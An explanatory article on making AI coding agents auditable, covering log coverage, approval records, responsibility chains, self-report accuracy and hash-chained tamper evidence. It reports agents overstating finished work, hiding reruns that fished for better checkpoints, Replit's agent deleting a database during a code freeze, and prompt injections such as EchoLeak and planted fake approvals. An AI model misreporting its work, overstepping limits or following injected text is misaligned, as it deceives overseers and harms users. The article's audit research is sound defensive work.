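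A finished standard would make logs easier to combine but wouldn't make them complete, because the harness still has to produce the spans. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is fine for measuring how fast a service is, but it is poorly suited to audit because it might leave out PAY-17 altogether.

### Cowork and other gaps

Products can also leave some kinds of work out of a company's audit system. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent that works with files on a person's computer, launched in early 2026 with such a gap. On February 13, Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, a guide for businesses, warned that Cowork sessions didn't appear in Claude's audit logs, its data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their employees use Claude. Cowork stored the conversation history on the user's machine, so a company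 that paid for Anthropic's enterprise auditing could still have had no central record of what Cowork did.

Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a test version, for enterprise customers, that provides transcripts from Anthropic's servers. The transcripts include prompts, responses, tool activity and the user's verified identity. The listed tool content covers web tools and tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A company that wants evidence of local commands, such as the test runs on PAY-17, would need to check that the transcripts include them.

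Whether the Compliance API has a transcript of a Claude Code session depends on how people run it. The API covers sessions in the terminal and the desktop app, but not sessions on the web or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. If one engineer at the shop used the terminal and another used Amazon's platform, the same ticket could produce a transcript for the first engineer and none for the second.

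Companies can also export Cowork's activity in OpenTelemetry's format once an administrator supplies a destination. Current versions of the desktop app send only metadata by default, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. A company can add prompts, responses and tool inputs for sessions that start in the desktop app. Exports from sessions that start on the web or on a phone, and from scheduled tasks in the cloud, never include them. Some older desktop versions send content by default, so the level of detail may vary between computers until everyone has updated.

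Cowork's export is better than the Managed Agents log in one respect. It records whether a user approved an action or Cowork went ahead under existing permissions, and it includes the user's email address. For the 10:15 approval on PAY-17, those details would help answer the question that the Managed Agents event does not.

A log's name doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. Claude's audit logs, for example, export the identifiers of chats but not their titles or content, according to Anthropic's guidance for administrators. To find most of these gaps before relying on a product, a company can give the agent a harmless task with one test that is certain to fail, run the task in each app that employees use, and look for the failure in the exported record.

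## What must a record contain to settle an audit?

To tell whether an agent broke a rule, an auditor needs the facts that the rule depends on. Companies usually decide what to log long before anyone asks about a specific rule, so even a log with thousands of events can lack those facts.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to identify those facts in *Auditable Agents*. They first distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. The goal is accountability, which means that somebody can determine whether the system followed the rules and, if it didn't, who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing means examining that evidence. A company can start auditing after an incident, but by then it's too late to add auditability. For example, if nobody stored the 10:06 test output on PAY-17, an auditor can't recover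 it.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict and work back to what the record must contain. They argue that a defensible verdict identifies an action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration.

A full verdict on the PAY-17 deployment might read as follows. The agent deployed the new retry limit at 10:16. Two tests had failed ten minutes earlier, and the agent had rerun the suite without them. One named employee had delegated the ticket, and another had approved the deployment at 10:15, so it complied with the shop's rule that every deployment needs an earlier approval. The evidence comes from a log on a server for which the agent had no credentials.

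A record can easily leave out context that an auditor needs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the check.

The framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It doesn't cover rules that need judgement, such as one against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. A manager's first question about PAY-17 might be whether it was reasonable to skip two failing tests, and the framework doesn't cover that either.

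Nian and colleagues defend their list by arguing that each of its five parts can fail while the other four hold, and that other candidates, such as speed, fit under one of the five. The list works well as a checklist, but they have no formal proof that it is complete and haven't yet used it for a full audit of a deployed system.

### Coverage and fidelity

The paper also proposes ways to score a record. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of necessary details that the record preserves for those that appear.

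PAY-17 has six relevant actions: the edit, two test runs, the approval, the deployment and the closing of the card. Git contains only the edit, so its coverage is 17%, although its fidelity for that edit is excellent. An export with just the name, time and success or failure of each tool call includes everything except the approval, which isn't a tool call, so its coverage is 83%. But if reconstructing a call takes its name, time, input and full output, the export has only two of the four, so its fidelity is 50%.

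A log can score high on both coverage and fidelity and still mislead. Suppose it preserves all four details of all six actions, except the input of the 10:09 command. Its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 96%, but the missing input contained the option that skipped the failing tests.

Nian and colleagues score context similarly, by the share of phases that the record shows and the amount of work in the missing ones. A log that shows nine phases out of ten might lack a single step or a thousand. They also acknowledge a harder problem, that a phase missing from the record may never have happened. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell whether it did.

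A company can set its own minimum for each score, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set it. Because so much can hide in 4%, it seems safer to check that the record could show whether each rule was followed.

### When one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Such a check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. According to Proposition 1 in the paper, the third result occurs when a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, however many events the record holds.

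The proof is short. To decide a rule, an auditor needs every field the rule requires and can gather those fields from all the entries that bear on it. If a required field is missing from every entry, the auditor can't decide the rule. Nian and colleagues admit that this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". But it explains why a company can log far more and still be unable to decide the rule.

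The log for PAY-17 shows that the agent followed the rule "no deployment without earlier approval", because it has an approval at 10:15 and a deployment at 10:16. Without the time of the approval, the log would still show that somebody approved and that the agent deployed, but the approval could have come at 10:20, after the deployment. The auditor couldn't decide whether the agent complied, even if the log included every line of output from both test runs.

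This rule depends only on the order of events, so if the harness numbers its entries, the numbers are enough. Clock times are essential when a rule includes a period, such as "approval within the previous hour", or when different systems record the approval and the deployment. In the second case, the clocks also have to agree. On PAY-17, an error of just over a minute would reverse the apparent order.

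If a log contains no approval at all, Proposition 1, read literally, makes the case undecidable because the approval time is missing from every entry, even though it looks like a clear violation. Somebody may have approved the deployment in a chat message, so the record can prove a violation only if it shows that there was no approval. A compulsory approval field on every deployment entry, with "none" as a possible value, would show this.

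Here are four rules the shop might have, checked against a log whose approval event contains an answer and a time but no approver and no software version:

| Rule | What the record must contain | Result on PAY-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval comes before deployment | The order of the two events | Complied |
| All 40 tests pass before deployment | The test commands and their output | Violated |
| The approver isn't the person who delegated the ticket | The identities of both people | Undecidable |
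| The deployed version is the approved version | The version in both entries | Undecidable |

The log settles half of the rules. Recording the approver and the version would settle the rest.

### Replaying old logs against rules

An experiment mentioned in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests that agent logs often lack information an audit needs. Researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order and timing of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

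In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used three public collections of agent runs. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails and other data can hijack an agent, STAC contains attacks that unfold over several harmless-looking steps, and R-Judge contains examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. The researchers found explicit approvals in 6 of 483 STAC attacks, 2 of 571 R-Judge records and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs. All three collections preserved the order of events, but none had real timestamps. The researchers therefore had to write their own logs to test timed rules, such as one that allows a data export only within 24 hours of consent.

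The missing approvals made the other rules very crude, because a rule that requires approval before every risky action will flag all of them if the log never contains approvals. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On its banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work. Kekatos and colleagues note that a simple keyword search would have produced the same results.

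The three collections come from safety research and were not designed for audit, so they don't show what companies' own logs contain. In AgentDojo, the user sends the agent a single message and has no later chance to approve anything. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. They conclude that the shortage is specific to attack collections and does not apply to agent logs in general. Shah and Kathrotia cite the study as evidence that current traces omit key fields, a broader claim than the study supports.

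The comparison also shows that an approval field will stay empty unless the process has a step at which a person can approve. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so the user's permission exists only as ordinary text in their messages. An auditor who searched for approval events would find none, and would then have to work out which action each "yes" referred to.

A field also has to come from a trustworthy source. In one test, the researchers flagged a bank transfer only if the payee hadn't appeared in earlier account data. This cut false alarms on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. They then planted one line of text, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker as a payee, and the check accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. Trusting only values returned by a lookup the agent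 had made stopped this attack completely without reducing accuracy, although an attacker who controlled the account system could still evade the check.

The same trick could work on PAY-17. Suppose the agent reads a file in the repository that contains the line "Approved by the release manager, 10:12". An audit program that searched the log's text for approvals would count that line as an approval, but a program that accepted only the harness's own approval events would not.

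Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the affected object, the recipient, the source of the information, identifiers for the approval and the session, the state before and after, and a label for how much to trust the source. They argue that recording these fields adds little overhead because the harness has all of this information when it calls a tool. That seems too optimistic about the state after the event, at least for a deployment, where the deployment service may be the only source for what took effect.

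Shah and Kathrotia would also record the responsible person and how many times the agent has used each approval. The count would help if the reply to the 10:16 deployment got lost and the agent deployed again. Without the count, the log would show one valid approval and two deployments, but not whether the person had agreed to the second. They also want the harness to record which of the user's instructions survive each compaction. They cite tests in which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints, so it could easily drop a rule like "Don't deploy if any test fails".

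### Who was responsible

In the deployment on PAY-17, one person delegated the ticket to the agent, the agent called a deployment tool, the tool changed the live service, and another person gave approval. Nian and colleagues trace such a chain backwards from whatever carried out the action, and count it as complete only if the record goes back to the person who started it. They found the full chain hard to capture. Aegis, a program some of the same researchers built to check and record tool calls, added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds per call. It recorded which agent made a call and in which session, but not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

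The chain needs separate identities, starting with one for the agent. Senthil Nathan's *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* describes how Linear provides this. When a company installs an agent, Linear creates a dedicated user for the agent, with its own access token and permissions. The agent's actions on the board then appear under its own name, not an engineer's.

The record also needs a field for the person who delegated the work. Linear uses the assignee field, since the assignee stays responsible after delegating an issue. Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* give the reason: "An agent cannot be held accountable". The agent has appeared on the card as a contributor since July 2025, according to Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK* (2025). Before then, an agent could have dozens of issues assigned to it, and a colleague who disagreed with its work had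 no obvious person to talk to.

Jira instead lists agents alongside people in its assignee field, and Atlassian promotes this as a way to know which agent is responsible for a task. An auditor would still have to find the responsible person elsewhere.

Linear's rule establishes who has to answer for the work, but it doesn't show that this person supervised the agent or read its output. According to Linear's *Assigning issues*, users can also replace or remove the agent at any time, and they can remove the assignee. For PAY-17, the auditor needs to know who held each role between 10:04 and 10:17, which may differ from what the card shows a month later.

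A code commit can link the people involved to the session, as Copilot's commits on GitHub do. According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, those commits are also digitally signed. The signature helps show where a commit came from, but it isn't evidence that the code is correct.

These identities mostly help inside one company. A bank or an online shop that receives a request from another company's agent can't see that company's board. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents attach an identifier to such requests. The identifier could lead to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the agent for users). If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier in the agent's transactions to its card and ask the deployer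 to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Chan and colleagues combined identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. They presented all three as options that needed more research, partly because detailed records of an agent can reveal a lot about its user. Monitoring does not have to store anything, so by itself it may leave an auditor with nothing to examine. People who run a downloadable agent on their own hardware can also avoid deployers and any identifiers that deployers add.

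### How shared accounts break the chain

The chain from the person who requests a task to the agent that does it can easily break in ordinary work. In *Linear assign somebody else's agent*, a discussion on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, a team wanted one shared agent to which anyone could delegate tasks from Linear. On the team's plan, each cloud agent belonged to an individual's Cursor account. The suggested workaround was for a marketer to create a task with a special label and for the account's owner to then assign Cursor to it.

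That's a sensible way to get the work done, but the record would then name the account's owner as the person who delegated the task, although the idea and the instructions came from the marketer. An auditor could learn of the marketer's role only from the ticket's history. The alternative, on a more expensive plan, was a service account, which belongs to no one person. If several people use one and nothing else records who made each request, an auditor can trace a request to the account but not to a person.

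The same thing can happen with approvals. Suppose four people at the shop share a login called "release-team", and the log shows that "release-team" approved the deployment at 10:15. The auditor can still tell whether approval came before deployment. But if the person who delegated PAY-17 is one of the four, the auditor can't tell whether a second person approved the deployment. More detailed logging of the agent wouldn't help, because the shared login doesn't identify which of the four gave the approval.

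### What a recorded approval proves

The record of an approval should include more than the decision and its time. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) record each approval as an event with the person who decided, the reasons, the scope, any conditions, and references to supporting evidence such as test reports. They designed this for decisions about models, such as whether to release a new version, but the fields suit PAY-17 well. A reference to the 10:09 test report would show which results the approver was supposed to rely on.

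The record must also include the company's settings at the time. On GitHub, a person who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the number a repository requires, so somebody else has to approve it too. GitHub also used to require a person to approve every run of its automated workflows on Copilot's changes. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this requirement off, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. A missing approval could therefore mean that somebody broke the rule or that the rule no longer applied, and an auditor needs the history of the setting to know which.

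The approver may not be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a test version in which Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default. If new commits arrive after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human one. This helps tie the approval to the version Copilot reviewed, but an auditor who sees "1 of 1 required approvals" still has to check who or what gave it.

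Even a named employee's approval doesn't prove the employee examined the work. In Every's *How to design for human agent interaction*, Linear's chief executive warns that keeping a human in the loop, taken literally, can mean a person approves every step. Someone with thirty requests to approve in a morning probably won't read the test output for each one, but the log will contain the same "allow" whether or not they read it.

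It would help to store exactly what the approval request displayed. If the approver of PAY-17 saw only "38 passed", the agent's report misled them. If the screen also showed "2 skipped" and the earlier failures, the approver had a fair chance to stop the deployment but didn't. The approval event could be identical in both cases, but most people would judge the approver very differently. A comment asking why two tests were missing would be better evidence of a review than the approval itself.

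### When the question is why

An audit may show that the shop's agent broke a rule by skipping two tests without showing why it skipped them. The shop needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat. The standing instructions might have told the agent to skip unreliable tests, or a file in the repository might have contained a planted instruction. The harness might also have cut off the test output, so that the model never received the details of the failures.

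In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator would need to tell such explanations apart. They ask for activity logs of every component, not only the model: the prompts, the outside information the model received, its reasoning text, its actions, and the harness's inputs and outputs. They also want system documentation, including the exact model version and a log of recent changes. For each tool, investigators should be able to find out how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after use, and which errors occurred. The tool calls alone may not show, for example, whether the agent used a person's credentials or the developer's.

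Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public reports describe the attack well, but they don't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that to find the cause and judge whether the fix was adequate, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

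*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a later paper on reporting incidents with agents, puts even more weight on the agent's input, because manipulated text may be gone by the time anyone investigates. If an agent can rewrite its own memory, the paper calls for a full copy of that memory, not just a version number. It also calls for a record of how much autonomy the agent had in practice. For PAY-17, that would mean recording whether the agent had to ask before deploying or the shop had merely chosen to make it ask that day.

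Even all of this may not establish the cause. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a record can show that one event followed another without showing that the first caused the second. If the agent read a suspicious file at 10:08 and skipped the tests at 10:09, the file is a likely cause, but the record doesn't prove it. The shop could test the idea by running the agent many times with and without the file. That requires the same model version, settings and harness, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to be ready to give investigators access to them after a serious incident.

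## How accurate is the agent's own account of its work?

Agents often misreport their work, usually by making it look more finished than it is. The rates reported in 2026 studies range from under 2% to more than 80%, mostly because the studies count different things.

### What the agent wrote and what software recorded

Cards and pull requests mix self-reports with observed records, often within a single entry. Suppose PAY-17 also had a pull request:

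| Entry | Self-report | Observed record |
|---|---|---|
| Card status | The judgement that the work is done | The time of the change and the account that made it |
| Card comment | The text | The time of posting |
| Pull request description | The text, including any test output the agent pasted in | The time of posting |
| Commit | The message | The changed lines |
| Test results | Any summary the agent typed | Results from tests that the company's server ran |
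| Reply to a reviewer | "Fixed" | The later commit, if there is one |

Pasted test output is the easiest to misjudge. It looks like a log, but the agent chose which lines to include.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how reliably agents report progress, makes the same separation. It uses only the environment's record, not the model's report, to decide whether a task is finished. Most of the measurements below also compare an agent's text with something the agent didn't write.

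### Descriptions of pull requests

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. A program scored each pull request's description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. The program found a serious mismatch in 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

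The true rate is probably somewhat higher. In a sample of 600 that two researchers labelled by hand, the program found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

The researchers also sorted 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches by type. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the pull request didn't contain. In another 22%, the description left out significant changes.

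Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches and 80% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the published figures give about 62% against 82%. Some mismatched descriptions were placeholders such as "I'm starting to work on it", so part of the gap may come from drafts that the agent never finished. The association between mismatches and rejection remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent and the size of the change, but they don't claim that the mismatches caused the rejections.

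For an auditor, the roughly 115 mismatched pull requests that maintainers accepted are the bigger worry, because their descriptions are now part of the change history.

People write poor descriptions too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared descriptions with code changes, and on one measure of similarity agents averaged 0.94 and humans 0.93. Agents seem to describe code about as well as people do, although these scores mostly capture whether the text and the code are about the same thing. A description of PAY-17 that read "Raises the retry limit to five. All tests pass" could score well even if the tests had failed, because the code change contains nothing about the tests.

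### Claims about what happened

Someone has to compare an agent's report with the session log to catch a false claim about tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports this way, using real coding sessions from SWE-chat that developers agreed to make public. The researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

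The reports counted in the 37% could still be useful. More than a third of them had only one such claim, and some of the claims went beyond the evidence without being demonstrably false. The developers were early adopters working in public repositories, so the rate inside companies could differ.

The researchers separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Often the agent had done real work, and the error was in what it concluded from that work:

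- An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to one line, which showed that the checker had examined 236 files, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.
- Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the pull request used.
- A third reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after pushing a fix. The health check was real, but it was for the previous version.

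Each of these reports would look better supported than a bare assertion because an auditor could find a real test run or health check to go with it.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved an inaccurate self-report. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although objections became rarer overall. These figures can't include false reports that developers believed, which are the ones most likely to still be uncorrected at an audit.

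### Reports on unfinished work

The highest rates of inaccurate reporting come from tests of how agents describe work they haven't finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review, for example to find security flaws in a billing service, and asked each agent what its review had covered. They then checked the tool records, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

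The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs and didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5%. Its report was therefore misleading in about 80% of incomplete runs, or a little over half of all runs.

The false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the rest.

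These rates shouldn't be applied to a one-line change like PAY-17. Smyth and colleagues built demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The models they tested, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, also now have successors.

A status field filled in by an agent isn't necessarily more reliable than its written account. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status, the agent had written "success". The models tested were old and included GPT-4o.

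Advani also examined customer-service tests with newer models. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when somebody can check them, but only one set of tasks allowed such checks, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

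### What Epoch AI found in research write-ups

A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

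The write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol both made the results look better than they were. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between such runs, so an agent that keeps the best of many scores can make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns in the transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with better scores. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had drawn on.

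Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and they leave open whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or just incoherent. An auditor who checked only the sentences in the reports might have found nothing wrong. The auditor would find the reruns only by also checking the log for important events that the report leaves out. If the agent on PAY-17 had run unreliable tests ten times and reported the single run without failures, the auditor would need to count the runs in the log.

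### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based software development platform. SFist (2025) reported that the agent deleted the production database during a code freeze, despite clear instructions not to change anything.

In posts reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that when asked about recovery, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own documentation, according to which a rollback includes database changes. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups.

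The agent's mistake about recovery could have done as much harm as the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost even though Replit could restore it. When an agent reports that something can't be done, it's worth trying anyway if the attempt is safe.

Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up its actions. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have fabricated its false statement about recovery, or might not have known about the available options. An investigator couldn't tell which from the agent's text alone, and would want to know whether the agent had looked up how rollback worked and what it had found.

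Later, under questioning, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", Tom's Hardware reported. This apparent confession is another self-report from an agent that had just been wrong about the rollback. A database log could confirm that the agent ran the deletion command, but not that it panicked.

### Possible causes

An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. It may have lost context, such as a failed test result that compaction removed. A false report can also arise when a main agent delegates work to a subagent, receives a short summary and repeats it to the user with less detail or more confidence. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

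Training is a third possible cause of inaccurate reports. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can earn the same reward as finished work. Even an accurate grader might not prevent this if the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, because the model then never learns the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished.

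The experiments partly separate these causes. Smyth and colleagues chose sets of files that fitted in every model's context window, so lack of space can't explain why some files went unread. They also ran six of the models with subagents either required or forbidden. Agents covered all the files more often when they used subagents. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models misled more often with subagents than without, and the GPT models misled in nearly every case either way. Relayed summaries may therefore make the problem worse for some models, but agents also misreport work they did alone.

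Smyth and colleagues didn't test how training affects the accuracy of these reports, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The fix may not have carried over to file reviews, or the rest of the training may still have favoured claims of success. Telling which explanation is right would take experiments that vary the training.

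Ordinary session logs contain even less information about causes. When Tang and colleagues had a model assign causes to the inaccurate self-reports, 48.17% of the assignments were "cannot determine". Context loss accounted for only 4.3% of all episodes they studied, but the true share might be higher because compaction can easily leave no trace in a conversation.

On PAY-17, the log can help an auditor judge whether the agent wrote "All tests pass" because it had lost context. The 10:09 command skipped exactly the two tests that had failed, so the model almost certainly still had the failures in its context then. Lost context is an unlikely explanation if the log contains no compaction marker between 10:09 and 10:17, but it remains possible if there is one. Either way, the auditor can't tell from the log whether training made the agent more likely to write the comment.

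### Checking "All tests pass"

To check a self-report, an auditor has to turn it into claims specific enough to be wrong. For "All tests pass", that means asking which tests, on which version of the code, and in which run.

In the last run before the comment, at 10:09, 38 of the shop's 40 tests passed and 2 were skipped. The names in the 10:06 output show that the skipped tests are the ones that had failed, and the agent made no edits between the two runs, so it hadn't fixed anything. It deployed the version it had tested. The comment is therefore true only of the 38 tests that ran, but most readers of the card would take it to mean all 40.

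The status "Done" needs a separate check, even though the change history contains the correct edit. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to search again. The search page still requested 100, which overrode the new default. The shop could have the same problem if its checkout page sends its own retry limit of three. To find out, somebody would have to check what the live service does when a card payment fails.

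Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state the version they checked, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. On PAY-17, the comment could have been: "38 of 40 tests passed on the 10:04 commit. The other two failed at 10:06, and I skipped them in the final run without fixing them." With a link to both runs, a reviewer could check this in a minute or two.

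Checking every sentence this carefully would use up much of the time the agent saved, so it makes sense to start with the claims somebody will rely on to merge, deploy or close something. Software can do some of the comparison, but it also misses false claims.

### Why keep the agent's account?

Despite these error rates, the agent's account is worth keeping alongside the observed record, because tool logs often don't show what the work was for. The log for PAY-17 contains a command that skips two tests, but not the reason for skipping them. Suppose the agent had added, "I skipped these because they need the payment provider's test server, which is down." The auditor could then check whether the server was down at 10:06, which they might not think to do without the comment.

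The stated reason might still not be the real one. Even if the server was down, the agent may have skipped the tests because they blocked the deployment. Longer explanations don't solve this. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, made the most false claims of success in the customer-service tests. In its reasoning during failed runs, the model tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

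But text the agent wrote can also be the best evidence against its report. Fable 5 itself made the remark about fishing for better checkpoints, and without that remark, the purpose of the reruns would have been much harder to establish from a list of training runs.

A false report is also evidence of what people knew. If a manager at the shop reads "All tests pass" at 10:20 and decides not to investigate complaints about failed payments, the comment helps explain that decision. If somebody later corrects the card, the shop should keep the original comment and add the correction below it.

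## How can a reader tell that a record was altered or cut short?

Reading a log carefully doesn't reliably show whether somebody has changed it. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 agent logs, such as removing a message or turning a failed test into a passed one. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. To make alterations detectable later, a company has to protect the log while the agent is working.

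### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0, none.** Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. Claude Code's local log is an example.
- **Level 1, append-only.** The system lets software add entries but not delete or reorder them. Nothing in the entries themselves would reveal a change if somebody got around that restriction.
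- **Level 2, hash-chained.** Each entry carries a short fingerprint, or hash, computed from its own content and the previous fingerprint.
- **Level 3, signed.** The recorder also adds digital signatures, which other people can check.

Most agent software is near the bottom of this scale. Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and it found none. The best three had an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and one of those added a checksum.

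The scale ranks techniques regardless of who controls them. An append-only log on another company's server could be better evidence than a signed log whose key is on the agent's machine.

### A chain of three entries

A toy version of a hash chain is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the log for PAY-17 has three entries, each represented by a number: 412 for the 10:04 edit, 77 for the 10:06 test run with two failures, and 905 for the 10:09 rerun that skipped them. The recorder computes each fingerprint, h, like this, starting from 0:

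h = (31 × previous h + entry) mod 997

"Mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The first fingerprint is 412. For the second, 31 × 412 + 77 is 12,849, which leaves a remainder of 885. For the third, 31 × 885 + 905 is 28,340, which leaves 424. The log stores each fingerprint next to its entry, and a reader checks the log by repeating the arithmetic.

Suppose somebody changes 77 to 78, so that the failed test run appears to have passed. The reader computes 886 for the second fingerprint, but the log has 885, so the reader knows something is wrong there. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every fingerprint from that point on. The last one becomes 455, and the chain is valid again.

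Cutting the log short is even easier. If somebody deletes the third entry, and with it the evidence of the skipped tests, the remaining fingerprints, 412 and 885, need no correction. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genomes for biological risks, points out that any valid chain is still valid if it stops early.

To expose these changes, the reader needs a witness, a party outside the log-keeper's control that stores the log's length and latest fingerprint. Here the witness holds "3 entries, 424":

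| What somebody does | Fingerprints in the log | Check of the chain alone | Check against the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 412, 885, 424 | Valid | Matches |
| Changes 77 to 78 | 412, 885, 424 | Broken at the second entry | Not needed |
| Changes 77 to 78 and recomputes the chain | 412, 886, 455 | Valid | Exposed, because 455 isn't 424 |
| Deletes the third entry | 412, 885 | Valid | Exposed, because there are two entries |

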